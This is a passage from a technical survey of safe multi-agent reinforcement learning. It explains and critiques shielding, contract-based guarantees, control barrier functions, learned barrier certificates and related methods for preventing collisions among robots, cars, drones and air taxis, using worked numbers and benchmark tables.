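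When the robots do see something, each local shield tracks every global situation that fits its robot's observations so far and allows only actions permitted in all of them. Sometimes no action qualifies, which Yang and Yoshida call a shield failure. They ran tests on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, using robots that chose at random among their allowed actions. The table gives percentages of runs.

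| Robots | Range of view | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | none | 72.7 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 1 cell | permissive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| 2 | none | permissive | 0.0 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | any | none | 96.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0.0 | 2.2 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0.0 | 41.4 | 25.6 |
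| 3 | 1 cell | cautious | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The zeros in the collision column need careful interpretation. A shield failure leaves a robot with no action that the shield can verify as safe, so a real robot would need another fallback in up to 41% of runs. The cautious shield never fails, but it mostly keeps the robots where they are. Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only when robots end up in the same cell, so two robots that swap places aren't counted.

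All the tests involved two or three robots on grids of at most 5 × 5 cells. The construction is unlikely to scale to much larger problems without shortcuts, because each local shield tracks sets of global shield states, and each global shield state contains a set of possible environment states. In the worst case, a local shield grows doubly exponentially with the number of environment states.

### Shields that merge when robots meet

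Robots that are far apart can't collide soon, so a program doesn't need to model them together. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that move with the robots instead of covering fixed regions, so robots no longer have to wait at the border between two regions. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When robots come close, their shields merge into one that accounts for all their positions and choices, and when they move apart, it splits again. But nearby robots have to share information, and if the whole team gathers in one place, the result is a central shield again.

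Looking only k steps ahead keeps the computation small enough to run while the robots move. Xiao and colleagues claim that the shields keep every step safe, but they prove only that each shield can prevent violations for its own k steps, not that a safe action will still exist when the next shield takes over. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) raise the same objection in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*.

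For example, the braking car from the first section needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s when it brakes at 2 m/s². A shield that looks three seconds ahead accepts any state from which the car can avoid a crash for three seconds, and a car braking fully needs only 51 m for that. The shield could therefore let the car approach at full speed until a crash was certain. A ten-second lookahead would be enough here if the program recomputed the shield at every step, because the car can stop within ten seconds. In general, the designer has to know how long a mistake can take to become an accident.

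In experiments with known dynamics, dynamic shields prevented all collisions among 4, 8 and 12 simulated agents with momentum. With 12 agents, MADDPG with a collision penalty averaged 38 collisions in one task and 44 in the other. The shielded agents had a strong brake, which makes a short lookahead less dangerous. Xiao and colleagues then removed the brake and replaced the known dynamics with a neural network trained on 300,000 rollouts. More than 90% of steps were still free of collisions, but that could mean a collision in almost one step out of ten. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee, and they did not analyse how the computing time grows.

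### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid modelling the whole team by letting each shield rely on guarantees from other shields. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars, numbered from the back. Car 10, at the front, behaves randomly and is not controlled by an agent. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once per second it chooses to accelerate or brake by 2 m/s² or to hold its speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so the cars can reverse. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m, and cars that touch are damaged and stop.

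Not every car can have a shield that keeps the gap ahead of it within these limits whatever the other cars do. Car 2 can't, because car 1 could run into it from behind, and both would stop. Car 2 could then do nothing if car 3 reversed into it or drove more than 200 m away. Letting car 2 see the gap behind it wouldn't help, because it still couldn't stop car 1 from hitting it.

Human drivers face the same problem and rely on the driver behind to brake. Brorholt and colleagues turn this habit into a proof by assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G if assumption A holds, and ⊤ stands for no assumption. For three agents, the rule is

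$$\frac{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \wedge G_2 \rangle\, C_3\, \langle G_3 \rangle}{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1 \,\|\, C_2 \,\|\, C_3\, \langle G_1 \wedge G_2 \wedge G_3 \rangle}$$

If the three statements above the line are true, the three agents together guarantee all three promises. In the platoon, the construction goes from back to front:

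1. The program computes a shield for car 1 that works whatever car 2 does. Car 1 can now promise never to hit car 2.
2. It computes a shield for car 2 in a model where car 1 keeps this promise. Crashes from behind no longer occur in the model, so a shield exists, and car 2 can make the same promise to car 3.
3. It continues in this way up to car 9.

The rule works because a shield only removes possible runs of the system, so a shield that is safe when the earlier cars meet their guarantees remains safe when later cars get shields too. The first car's shield assumes nothing about the other cars, which keeps the guarantees from being circular. Because each car sees only part of the state, the program counts an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. The cars exchange no messages while running.

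A local model is much smaller than a model of the whole platoon, so its shield takes less time to compute. If we count speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, one car's local model has about 50,000 states. A joint model has about 160 million states for three cars and about 6 × 10³² for ten.

| Problem | Central shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
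| 3 cars, gaps below 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% done | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 cars, gaps below 200 m | out of reach | 6.5 seconds |

Computing local shields takes no longer for ten cars than for three, because all the followers have the same kind of view and can use copies of one shield. A team of very different agents would need a separate computation for each agent.

Brorholt and colleagues write the guarantees by hand and call finding them an art. In their second example, ten chemical production units each have a 50-litre storage tank, and units 9 and 10 must never run empty because they supply the consumers. Unit 9 can't ensure this alone, since its one outside supplier can't meet the highest possible demand. They therefore had every unit guarantee that it won't run empty, although the safety requirement covers only two. Units 1 to 3 can meet this guarantee without help,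 units 4 and 5 can then rely on them, and so on through the network. The program computed the shields in less than a second.

### Learning one car at a time

Promises can also make learning easier. As long as car 8 might crash into car 9, what car 9 experiences depends on car 8's policy. Once shields rule out the crash, car 9 is affected only by the car in front, which no agent controls. Brorholt and colleagues use this for what they call cascading learning:

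1. Find an agent that none of the other untrained agents can affect. In the platoon, this is car 9.
2. Train this agent while the untrained agents act at random.
3. Fix its policy and repeat with the next agent, here car 8.

The cars therefore learn in order from front to back, the reverse of the order of their guarantees. While an agent learns, every other agent's policy is either already fixed or can't affect it. This removes the non-stationarity that prevents independent learners from converging. Brorholt and colleagues also prove that an agent's observations in training have the same probabilities as its observations when the whole team is running.

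The method works only if the dependencies contain no cycle, and the result may not be the best for the team, because each car minimises its own gap without accounting for how its braking affects the cars behind. If each training run has a single optimum and finds it, the policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can help one agent without hurting another. Policies can be Pareto optimal even if some change would narrow the average gaps of eight cars by 10 m each while widening car 9's by 1 m.

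In the tests, an agent's score was the sum of the gaps ahead of it over 100 seconds, so driving closer gave a lower, better score. With cascading learning under local shields, the total score fell as low as 26,435, an average gap of about 29 m per car. Cars that chose actions at random scored 71,871, or about 80 m per car. A central learner that picked actions for all nine cars at once barely improved on random choice, probably because it had to search too many joint actions.

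Brorholt and colleagues also trained MAPPO without a shield, adding a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. They doubled the penalty from 100 until safety began to get worse, and settled on 1,600. Costs varied widely between runs and often exceeded 100,000, mostly because of these penalties. But the best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, or about 19 m per car, well below that of the shielded cars. Its cars drove very close together, risking a crash.

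This comparison doesn't isolate the shield's effect on performance, because the two methods also use different learning algorithms. Cascading learning ignores the interests of the cars behind, so a better learner under the same shield might close part of the gap. In the chemical plant, safety and low cost did not conflict. Cascading learning had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central learner and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

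### Contracts whose promises depend on one another

An ordered proof needs a first agent that meets its requirement whatever the others do, and some teams have no such agent. Suppose robots fill every cell of a circular track, and each must advance at every step without hitting the robot ahead. They can all do this by advancing together, but no robot can meet this requirement alone, because it can advance safely only if the one ahead does too.

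Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all the promises at once. A contract is a list with one obligation per agent. The check has five steps:

1. Confirm that the obligations together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. Turn each obligation into an automaton that reports when the agent has broken it, and combine these automata with the model of the environment.
3. Delete every state in which some agent has broken its obligation.
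4. Delete every state that has no rectangle of joint actions certain to lead to a remaining state. Repeat this until there is nothing left to delete.
5. Certify the contract if the starting state remains. In each remaining state, choose one of the largest suitable rectangles and give each agent its own list of allowed actions, called a mask.

Step 4 resembles the deletion that produces a central shield. But a central shield needs only one safe joint action in each state, while local shields need a rectangle of them. On the circular track, the rectangle contains a single joint action, in which every agent advances.

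Circular arguments are often invalid. The statements "blue is safe if orange is safe" and "orange is safe if blue is safe" don't imply that either robot is safe, because both statements are also true when both robots crash. The contract check avoids this mistake because its proof uses induction forward in time, as the proof for a central shield does. The team starts in a state where no agent has broken an obligation. The masks keep it in such states, and each agent can follow its own mask whatever the others do.

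The game at the start of the section doesn't need circular reasoning. Agent 2 can always play 0, so an ordered proof that begins with agent 2 would also work. The method's contribution there is an automatic search. Before training, a program generates combinations of short obligations, runs the check on each and stores the certified contracts in a library.

During training, a selector looks for the contract under which the team earns most. It trains the team under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the average return. It then chooses the contract C with the highest value of

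$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + \max\{1, N\})}{N_C}}$$

μ̂ is the average return under contract C, N_C is the number of blocks trained under that contract, and N is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count for less because the policies have improved since. With a discount of 0.95 per block, a block loses half its weight after about 14 more blocks. The second term is a bonus for contracts that the selector has rarely tried lately. With β = 1 and N = 20, this bonus is about 1.74 for a contract with a count of 1 and 0.55 for one with a count of 10.

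The selector can't make the team unsafe, because it switches only between certified contracts and only between episodes. Suppose the two agents in the small game moved from a contract in which agent 2 plays 0 to one in which agent 1 plays 0. If agent 2 changed first, both might play 1. The agents therefore need to communicate briefly between episodes to agree on the next contract, but not during an episode.

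### Six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six small cooperative tasks. In three of them, no set of local shields can enforce the requirement without promises. In one of these three, Pressure Plate, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner's shield has to keep it out of every doorway, because a door holder might step off its plate. In the certified contract, the door holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal.

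| Task | Safety requirement | Learning agents | Local shields possible without promises? | Contracts checked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps stay within limits | 2 | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 2 | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 2 | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to lift food | 2 | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
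| Pressure Plate | The runner has a way back | 3 | no | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Robots make way for requested shelves | 2 | no | 1,369 | 16 |

In the three tasks where ordinary local shields exist, contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. The learning curves showing this are averaged over three training runs of a million steps each. Excluding the time to build the library, training took about as long as with ordinary shields, for example 0.80 hours instead of 0.81 in the foraging task.

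Few of the requirements concern physical danger. A failed attempt to lift food wastes time but harms nobody. The proofs still hold, since they cover any requirement of the form "this never happens", but the experiments provide little evidence about contracts for fast vehicles. The platoon tested had only three cars, with speeds of up to 2 m/s.

### What contracts cost

Checking all promises together loses the main advantage of the ordered method, in which Brorholt and colleagues compute each shield from one agent's view. A contract check instead goes through the states of the whole system combined with every agent's automaton, and the number of these combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. The ordered method is therefore better for a long platoon, where the order is obvious, while contracts suit small teams whose agents depend on each other.

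The theorem also assumes a finite model that contains every possible transition and correctly records every fact mentioned in an obligation. A contract certified with the corridor model that tracks only the gap could still let neighbouring robots collide at the wall.

Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from the current contract and its own past observations, but it doesn't have to know the other agents' masks. Adalat and colleagues state this requirement and leave it to the designer to meet. If blue's mask depends on orange's position and blue can't see or infer that position, blue can't work out its mask without a radio link.

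The reward guarantee is much weaker than the safety guarantee. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can reach the best safe return if the library contains a contract that permits an optimal policy. They don't prove that the library will contain one or that the selector will settle on it. In five of the six tasks, the search checked exactly one more contract than its set limit, so the limit probably ended the search before it had covered all the candidates. The libraries are also less varied than their size suggests, because at most two contracts per task had obligations stricter than the safety requirement.

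Promises also expose agents to one another's faults. In the two-agent game, a shield without promises keeps agent 1 at 0, which is safe even if agent 2's shield breaks and it plays 1. Under the contract, agent 1 may play 1, and if it does, the same fault leads to (1, 1). In the platoon, the promise has to come from a car with a working shield. If a human driver follows directly behind car 1, that driver has made no promise to avoid hitting it, so car 1 is in the same position that made a shield for car 2 impossible.

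## How are constraints enforced at every moment of continuous motion?

The shields in the last two sections rely on a finite model and check each joint action once per step. But a drone's position and speed vary continuously, and its motors can apply any thrust up to a maximum. Control engineers therefore describe safety with a function of the state instead of a table of states, and limit how fast the function's value may fall. This limit can enforce a hard constraint at every instant, even between steps. However, the designer needs equations of motion, and the strongest proofs cover only two robots at a time.

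### The control barrier function

A control barrier function B(s) is non-negative where the system is safe and negative where it is in danger. The controller may choose only actions a that satisfy

$$\dot B(s,a) + \gamma B(s) \ge 0$$

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes under the action and γ is a positive rate set by the designer (not the discount factor of earlier sections). B may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

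Suppose two robots are 2 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. B is their distance minus 1 m, so it starts at 1 m. If γ is 0.5 per second, the robots may approach each other at 0.5 m/s at most, or 0.25 m/s each if they split the limit equally. At a distance of 1.5 m, the limit halves to 0.25 m/s. Robots that always approach at the limit never reach 1 m, because their distance after t seconds is $1 + e^{-0.5t}$ metres, which is 1.37 m after two seconds and 1.08 m after five.

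In general, the condition means that $e^{\gamma t}B$ never decreases, so if B starts at or above zero, it stays there. As with a shield, the proof holds for a learned policy at any stage of training.

A safety filter applies the condition to such a policy and changes its actions as little as possible. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, use this filter for two cooperating agents:

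$$\min_{a_i,\,a_j}\; \lVert a_i - a_i^{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 + \lVert a_j - a_j^{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B + \gamma B \ge 0$$

Suppose the robots are 2 m apart, and the learned policies output approach speeds of 0.6 m/s for blue and 0.2 m/s for orange. The gap would then close at 0.8 m/s, which is 0.3 m/s too fast. The smallest correction subtracts 0.15 m/s from each robot's speed, leaving 0.45 and 0.05 m/s. A fixed limit of 0.25 m/s per robot would instead slow blue to 0.25 m/s and leave orange at 0.2 m/s.

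The joint filter wastes less speed, but both robots must solve the same problem with the same numbers, so each needs the other's proposed action. With a fixed share, each robot needs only the distance. If blue can't rely on any cooperation from orange, it must allow for orange's worst action. For example, if orange can approach at 1 m/s, blue must back away at 0.5 m/s.

### Limited motors and late measurements

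The robots in this example can change speed instantly. Most real robots control their acceleration, which affects the distance only after some time, so a filter based only on distance may intervene too late. For every relative position and speed, Choi and colleagues therefore calculate how close two vehicles would come if both avoided each other as well as their motors allow. B is this closest distance minus the required distance. The states with B ≥ 0 form the largest invariant safe set for the pair, and this set accounts for the limits on acceleration and turning.

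Their small Crazyflie drones, for example, accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s² and must stay 0.5 m apart. If two of them meet head-on at 0.5 m/s each and can only brake, they close at 1 m/s and slow down by a combined 1 m/s². The gap between them shrinks by 0.5 m before they stop, so they must start braking when they are 1 m apart. At 1 m/s each, they would have to start when they are 2.5 m apart.

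Air taxis, which Choi and colleagues also simulate, are harder to keep apart because they can't stop. They fly at 30 to 90 m/s, brake at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 0.1 radians per second, so their tightest turn at the normal speed of 57 m/s has a radius of 570 m. The state of a pair consists of five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each vehicle's speed. Computing B for all of these states took less than an hour on one graphics card and was done before any flight.

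The barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a computer sends commands only at intervals, every 0.1 seconds for these drones and every second for the air taxis. In the example with two robots, if both keep the permitted speed until the next command, B falls from 1 m to 0.5 m after one second, which is still safe, but would reach an unsafe −0.5 m after three seconds. For robots that can set their speed directly, the interval must not exceed 1/γ, which is two seconds here.

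Delay has a similar effect. If the same robots start at rest and always approach at the speed permitted by a one-second-old distance reading, they end up about 4 cm too close. They don't get too close if the delay is at most 1/(eγ), here about 0.74 seconds. With γ = 2, the robots could approach four times as fast at the same distance, but the longest safe delay would fall to 0.18 seconds.

### When a third robot makes the constraints conflict

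Three drones in a narrow corridor can be certain to violate a constraint even when each pair, considered alone, could avoid a violation. Suppose the middle drone hovers while the other two approach from opposite sides at 1 m/s. Each outer drone is 1.3 m from the middle one, the minimum separation is 0.5 m, and every drone can accelerate or brake at up to 0.5 m/s². If only one outer drone were approaching, it could brake while the middle drone moved away, and the gap would shrink by 0.5 m, less than the available 0.8 m. Without the middle drone, the outer two could also stop in time, because they are 2.6 m apart and don't have to start braking until 2.5 m. With all three present, the middle drone can't move away from one without approaching the other. The outer drones need a combined 2 m to stop, but they have only 1.6 m before one of them comes too close to the middle drone.

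Control theorists use the term "leaky corners" for states that satisfy every pairwise constraint but lie outside the invariant safe set of the whole group. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that came too close even though every pair had started in its safe set and all three were trying to avoid a collision. Computing the safe set for all three taxis takes nine numbers per state, compared with five for a pair. With 50 grid points for each number, the table would grow from about 300 million entries to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

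When robots can stop instantly, the constraints never conflict, because standing still satisfies all of them. But the robots may stand still forever. If two robots meet head-on, the smallest safe change to moving forward is to move forward more slowly, so the filter slows both until they hardly move. In open space, their policies could steer them around each other, but a third robot beside them can block the way.

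Choi and colleagues respond with three layers:

1. The learned policy tries to avoid crowded encounters. During training, an agent incurs a penalty if it has more than one other agent within a certain conflict range. The penalty grows with how close these agents are and how fast they approach.
2. If several agents are nearby anyway, a second component picks the neighbour with the lowest value of B, the one with which a collision is most imminent.
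3. The safety filter corrects the action with respect to that neighbour.

The theory behind the first layer is based on the worst a neighbour could do. If at most one neighbour can force a violation, the agent can coordinate with that one, while the others can stay clear whatever the agent does. Choi and colleagues prove this for one agent and its neighbours, but the neighbours' manoeuvres may still conflict with one another, so the formal guarantee covers only pairs of agents.

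The conflict range should be large enough that no neighbour outside it can force a violation. The range listed for the drones is 1 m, but at that distance two drones meeting head-on at top speed can no longer avoid coming too close. The guarantee also doesn't cover training, because the filter is off for the first half to let the agents explore.

In simulation, they compared the layered method with two others. DG-PPO learns its barrier function from experience, without a model. The exponential barrier function is a standard hand-written formula that doesn't account for motor limits. All policies were trained with four drones. The table gives the percentage of recorded data points in which drones were too close together, averaged over 25 episodes.

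| Method | 4 drones | 8 drones, starting and finishing in two lines |
|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 0.04 | 9.1 |
| Exponential barrier function | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Layered safety | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The layered method did not eliminate near-collisions in the air-taxi simulations. When eight vehicles merged into a single corridor towards San Francisco, near-collisions occurred in 0.021% of the data, half the rate of a version trained without the crowding penalty. The method also cut the average travel time from 618 to 451 seconds. Where two corridors crossed, its near-collision rate was 0.056%, compared with 0.058% for a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. The benefit there was mainly speed, with an average travel time of 661 seconds instead of 987.

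A hardware test with three Crazyflie drones showed how a filter can interfere with the task. The drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. In a team trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint, so it missed the waypoint and had to fly back. That team took 25.3 seconds, while a team trained with the layered method took 13.0. All the policies ran on one laptop, which received positions from a motion-capture system 100 times a second, so the test provides little evidence about drones that rely on their own sensors and radio links. Choi and colleagues also did not analyse the effect of limited communication range.

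### Certificates learned from data

For robots with many joints or complicated dynamics, computing B for every state is impossible. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as the barrier function, often together with the policy. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) lists three conditions that such a function has to meet:

1. B is non-negative in every starting state.
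2. B is negative in every dangerous state.
3. Wherever B is non-negative, the policy's actions satisfy the barrier condition.

Ames and colleagues proved in 2014 that if all three conditions hold, the system never enters a dangerous state, so the function serves as a certificate of safety.

Later methods represent the team as a graph that links any two agents close to each other. A graph neural network calculates a value for each agent from its neighbours, so the same network works for teams of any size. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for proving the safety of a team of any size with a single function of this kind. In tests of the method, a swarm of real drones swapped places and docked on a moving target without colliding. The method can use distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR) instead of exact positions.

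These proofs assume a valid certificate, which training doesn't guarantee. For example, the theorem in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) assumes that a suitable function exists, while training minimises the average error over a sample of states. The third condition has to hold in infinitely many states, and some of them can violate it even when the average error is low.

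Suppose an engineer checks a trained certificate in a million random states and finds no violation. With 95% confidence, the condition fails in at most about three states per million. If a run passes through 1,000 states that resemble the sample, up to 0.3% of runs could still encounter a violation. This bound doesn't hold if the policy reaches states unlike those sampled. DG-PPO's near-collisions rose when the team grew from four drones to eight, which suggests that this matters in practice. To rule out the remaining violations, a program has to check the network over whole regions of states instead of single points.

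Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim more in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* than a trained certificate can support. They train a MAPPO policy for the task and freeze it. They then train a second network to imitate the corrections of a barrier-function filter, and the agents add this network's output to the policy's action. This avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, but the network only approximates the filter, and only an exact filter enforces the barrier condition.

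According to the paper's abstract, the method consistently achieves zero violations, but the results table lists a 3.3% violation rate for a task in which agents spread out over landmarks.

| Method | Violation rate, % | Landmarks covered, % |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2 | 84.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4 | 80.9 |
| MACPO | 2.3 | 72.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | 3.3 | 82.9 |

The method removes about 90% of MAPPO's violations and covers almost as many landmarks, which is a good result for a learned correction. MACPO, which limits only the expected cost, had slightly fewer violations but covered far fewer landmarks. It is unclear what the rate measures, because Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which doesn't fit the numbers in their table.

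### Learning the invariant safe set with the policy

A valid certificate may cover only a small part of the invariant safe set, which restricts the agents more than safety requires. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* describes multi-agent dual policy iteration, a method that enlarges the known part of this set while the agents learn their task. Each agent has a safety policy, trained only to keep the team safe, and a task policy, trained to earn reward. The task policy may use only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe.

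The safety policies maximise a safety value. If h(x) is non-negative in safe states, the value of a state x under the joint safety policy π is

$$V_h(x) = \gamma_h \min\{\, h(x),\; V_h(x') \,\}$$

where x′ is the next state under π and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The minimum carries the worst future state back to the present. A state with a non-negative value is therefore one from which π stays safe forever, and these states form the set that the task policies may use. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

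1. It computes the safety value of the current safety policies.
2. It lets the agents improve their safety policies one after another, each taking the others' latest policies into account.
3. It updates the known safe set. Outside the set, the task policies copy the safety policies.
4. Inside the set, the agents improve their task policies one after another. Each may choose only actions that keep the next state in the set, given what the others do.

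Because the agents update one at a time, the number of actions to compare grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of agents. The known set never shrinks, and every agent always has at least one permitted action. The policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium.

With these single-agent updates, the safe set may be much smaller than the largest one possible. The robots on the full circular track in the previous section are safe only if they all advance together. If their initial safety policies keep every robot still, no robot can improve safety by moving alone, because it would hit the robot ahead. The algorithm would then find no safe states, although a safe joint policy exists.

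The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and exact values for all of them. For robots with continuous states and actions, the method uses neural networks instead of tables of values. Because the permitted actions can't all be listed, it enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, and the theorems no longer apply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this version earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations.

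### The epigraph form

Lagrange multipliers work especially badly when the limit is zero violations. The primal-dual loop lowers the multiplier only when the total violation is below the limit. Total violation can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall. Suppose the total violation averages 2 per run for the first 500 rounds and the multiplier's step size is 0.1. The multiplier reaches 100 and stays there even if the agents then stop violating the constraint. Any later violation enters the policy's update with 100 times its normal weight, which can undo much of what the agents have learned.

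Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, avoid multipliers by rewriting the problem. Let J(π) be a quantity that the team wants to minimise, such as travel time, and let h(π) be the worst violation during a run, which is at most zero if the run is safe. The epigraph form adds a ceiling z on J and looks for the lowest ceiling that a safe policy can meet:

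$$\min_z\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi\, \max\{\, h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z \,\} \le 0$$

The maximum is at most zero only if the policy is safe and stays under the ceiling. An example with three policies shows how the search works.

| Policy | J | h | Maximum for z = 5 | Maximum for z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 6 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Slow | 9 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

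No policy reaches zero with a ceiling of 5, but the medium policy does with a ceiling of 6, and it is the best safe policy of the three. The method subtracts z from J rather than multiplying anything by z, so a large z doesn't enlarge the updates.

Their algorithm, Def-MARL, trains one policy for many ceilings at once by giving it z as an input. After each step, it lowers the ceiling by the amount of J the team just used. During operation, each agent searches for the lowest ceiling at which its own network predicts no violation, and the team should then use the highest of these. If one agent needs 6 and another needs 8, both use 8. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same ceiling as a central calculation, provided no two ceilings lead to the same J.

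The theorem applies only if the agents exchange their ceilings, but the researchers skipped this exchange in most experiments because it made little difference. In six simulated tasks with three agents, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run without the exchange, and 96.9% to 99.0% did with it.

The remaining violations come partly from errors in the safety network. An agent can allow for these errors by requiring the predicted value to be below zero by some margin. In a task where three agents form a line, a larger margin made the team safer but raised J by up to a quarter.

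| Required margin | Agents safe throughout, % | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5 | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.127 |

These results cover three training runs and 32 starting positions, so the last row does not prove that violations never occur. A policy trained with eight agents also worked with 512 at the same density, where 99.5% of them stayed safe, which still leaves two or three unsafe agents per run. The constraint applies only at the time steps, so the method does not cover the motion between them.

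Zhang and colleagues also found why MAPPO-Lagrangian depends so much on its settings. The official code updates the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on constraint violations, with a step size of only 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier hardly moves from its starting value and works like a fixed penalty. When they raised the step size to 0.003, the smallest value at which the agents did not ignore the constraint, training was less stable than with Def-MARL.

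They then flew real Crazyflie drones through a narrow corridor to a set of goals, without assigning a goal to any drone. Three drones succeeded from all 16 random starting arrangements by passing through one after another. They compared this with model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model. With a central planner, it never succeeded, because only the drones nearest the goals moved. When each drone planned for itself, it succeeded in ten of the 16 attempts, and in some of the others the drones came too close to each other. Succeeding in all 16 attempts is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence.

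### Moving along a constraint manifold

A barrier filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem for every agent at every step, which slows down training. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this optimisation with a formula. For each constraint, the method adds a variable μ that must always equal the remaining safety margin. For the two robots that are 2 m apart, μ is 1 m. The combinations of state and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and every point on it is safe.

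The controller's output has three parts. The first cancels any motion that would carry the system off the surface, the second pulls the system back if it has drifted off, and the third moves it along the surface towards its goal. The rate at which μ can shrink falls to zero as μ does, so the robots slow down near the limit, as they would with a barrier function. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run on the same hardware would take 9.4 hours with the formula and 137 hours with a barrier filter.

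The guarantee consists of two theorems. The single-agent theorem shows that an agent starting near the surface will converge to it. The team theorem shows that all agents stay safe if each starts exactly on its own surface. Both theorems depend on a rank condition, which in practice means that an agent can't have more active constraints than independent controls. A robot moving in a plane has two controls, so the condition fails if three neighbours are at the minimum distance at once. The single-agent theorem also assumes that the motors are always strong enough to carry out the required action.

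The proof for teams has a further gap. The safety margin includes a braking distance that depends on how fast two agents approach each other, so the margin's rate of change depends on the neighbour's current acceleration. The controller has to cancel this effect exactly, but the theorem assumes only that each agent can observe its neighbours' positions and velocities, which don't determine their current acceleration.

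A learned policy gives each agent a new intermediate target every eight steps, and the fixed controller steers the agent towards it. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes the learning problem stationary and that MAPPO keeps its convergence guarantees. The fixed controller removes one source of change, but the problem is still non-stationary because the agents' target-setting policies change together. MAPPO also has no general convergence guarantee.

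In these results, the controller provides most of the safety, while the learned targets prevent much of the deadlock. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe, then the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Simulated task | Straight to the goal | With the safe controller | With learned targets as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots spreading out over goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
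| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones with simplified dynamics | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
| Drones with realistic dynamics | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

For the bicycle-like vehicles, the controller alone made agents much safer but slightly less successful, because some got stuck. Policies trained with three agents remained almost completely safe in teams of up to 21.

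Guo and colleagues trace the remaining violations, which affect less than 2% of agents, to four departures from the theorem's assumptions. The simulator moves in steps instead of continuously, and each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. An agent also sometimes has more active constraints than controls, and its estimates of its neighbours' states contain errors. Real robots would have all four problems. The method is also poorly suited to tasks that require contact, such as carrying or pushing an object.

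## Can a trained team be verified?

Verification leaves the agents unchanged, whereas the shields and safety filters in the last three sections restrict what agents can do. After training, an engineer freezes the policies, states a requirement and runs a program that examines every behaviour the policies allow. The program may prove the requirement or return a counterexample, such as a starting position from which two robots collide. It may also run out of time or memory, or produce bounds too loose to decide the question.

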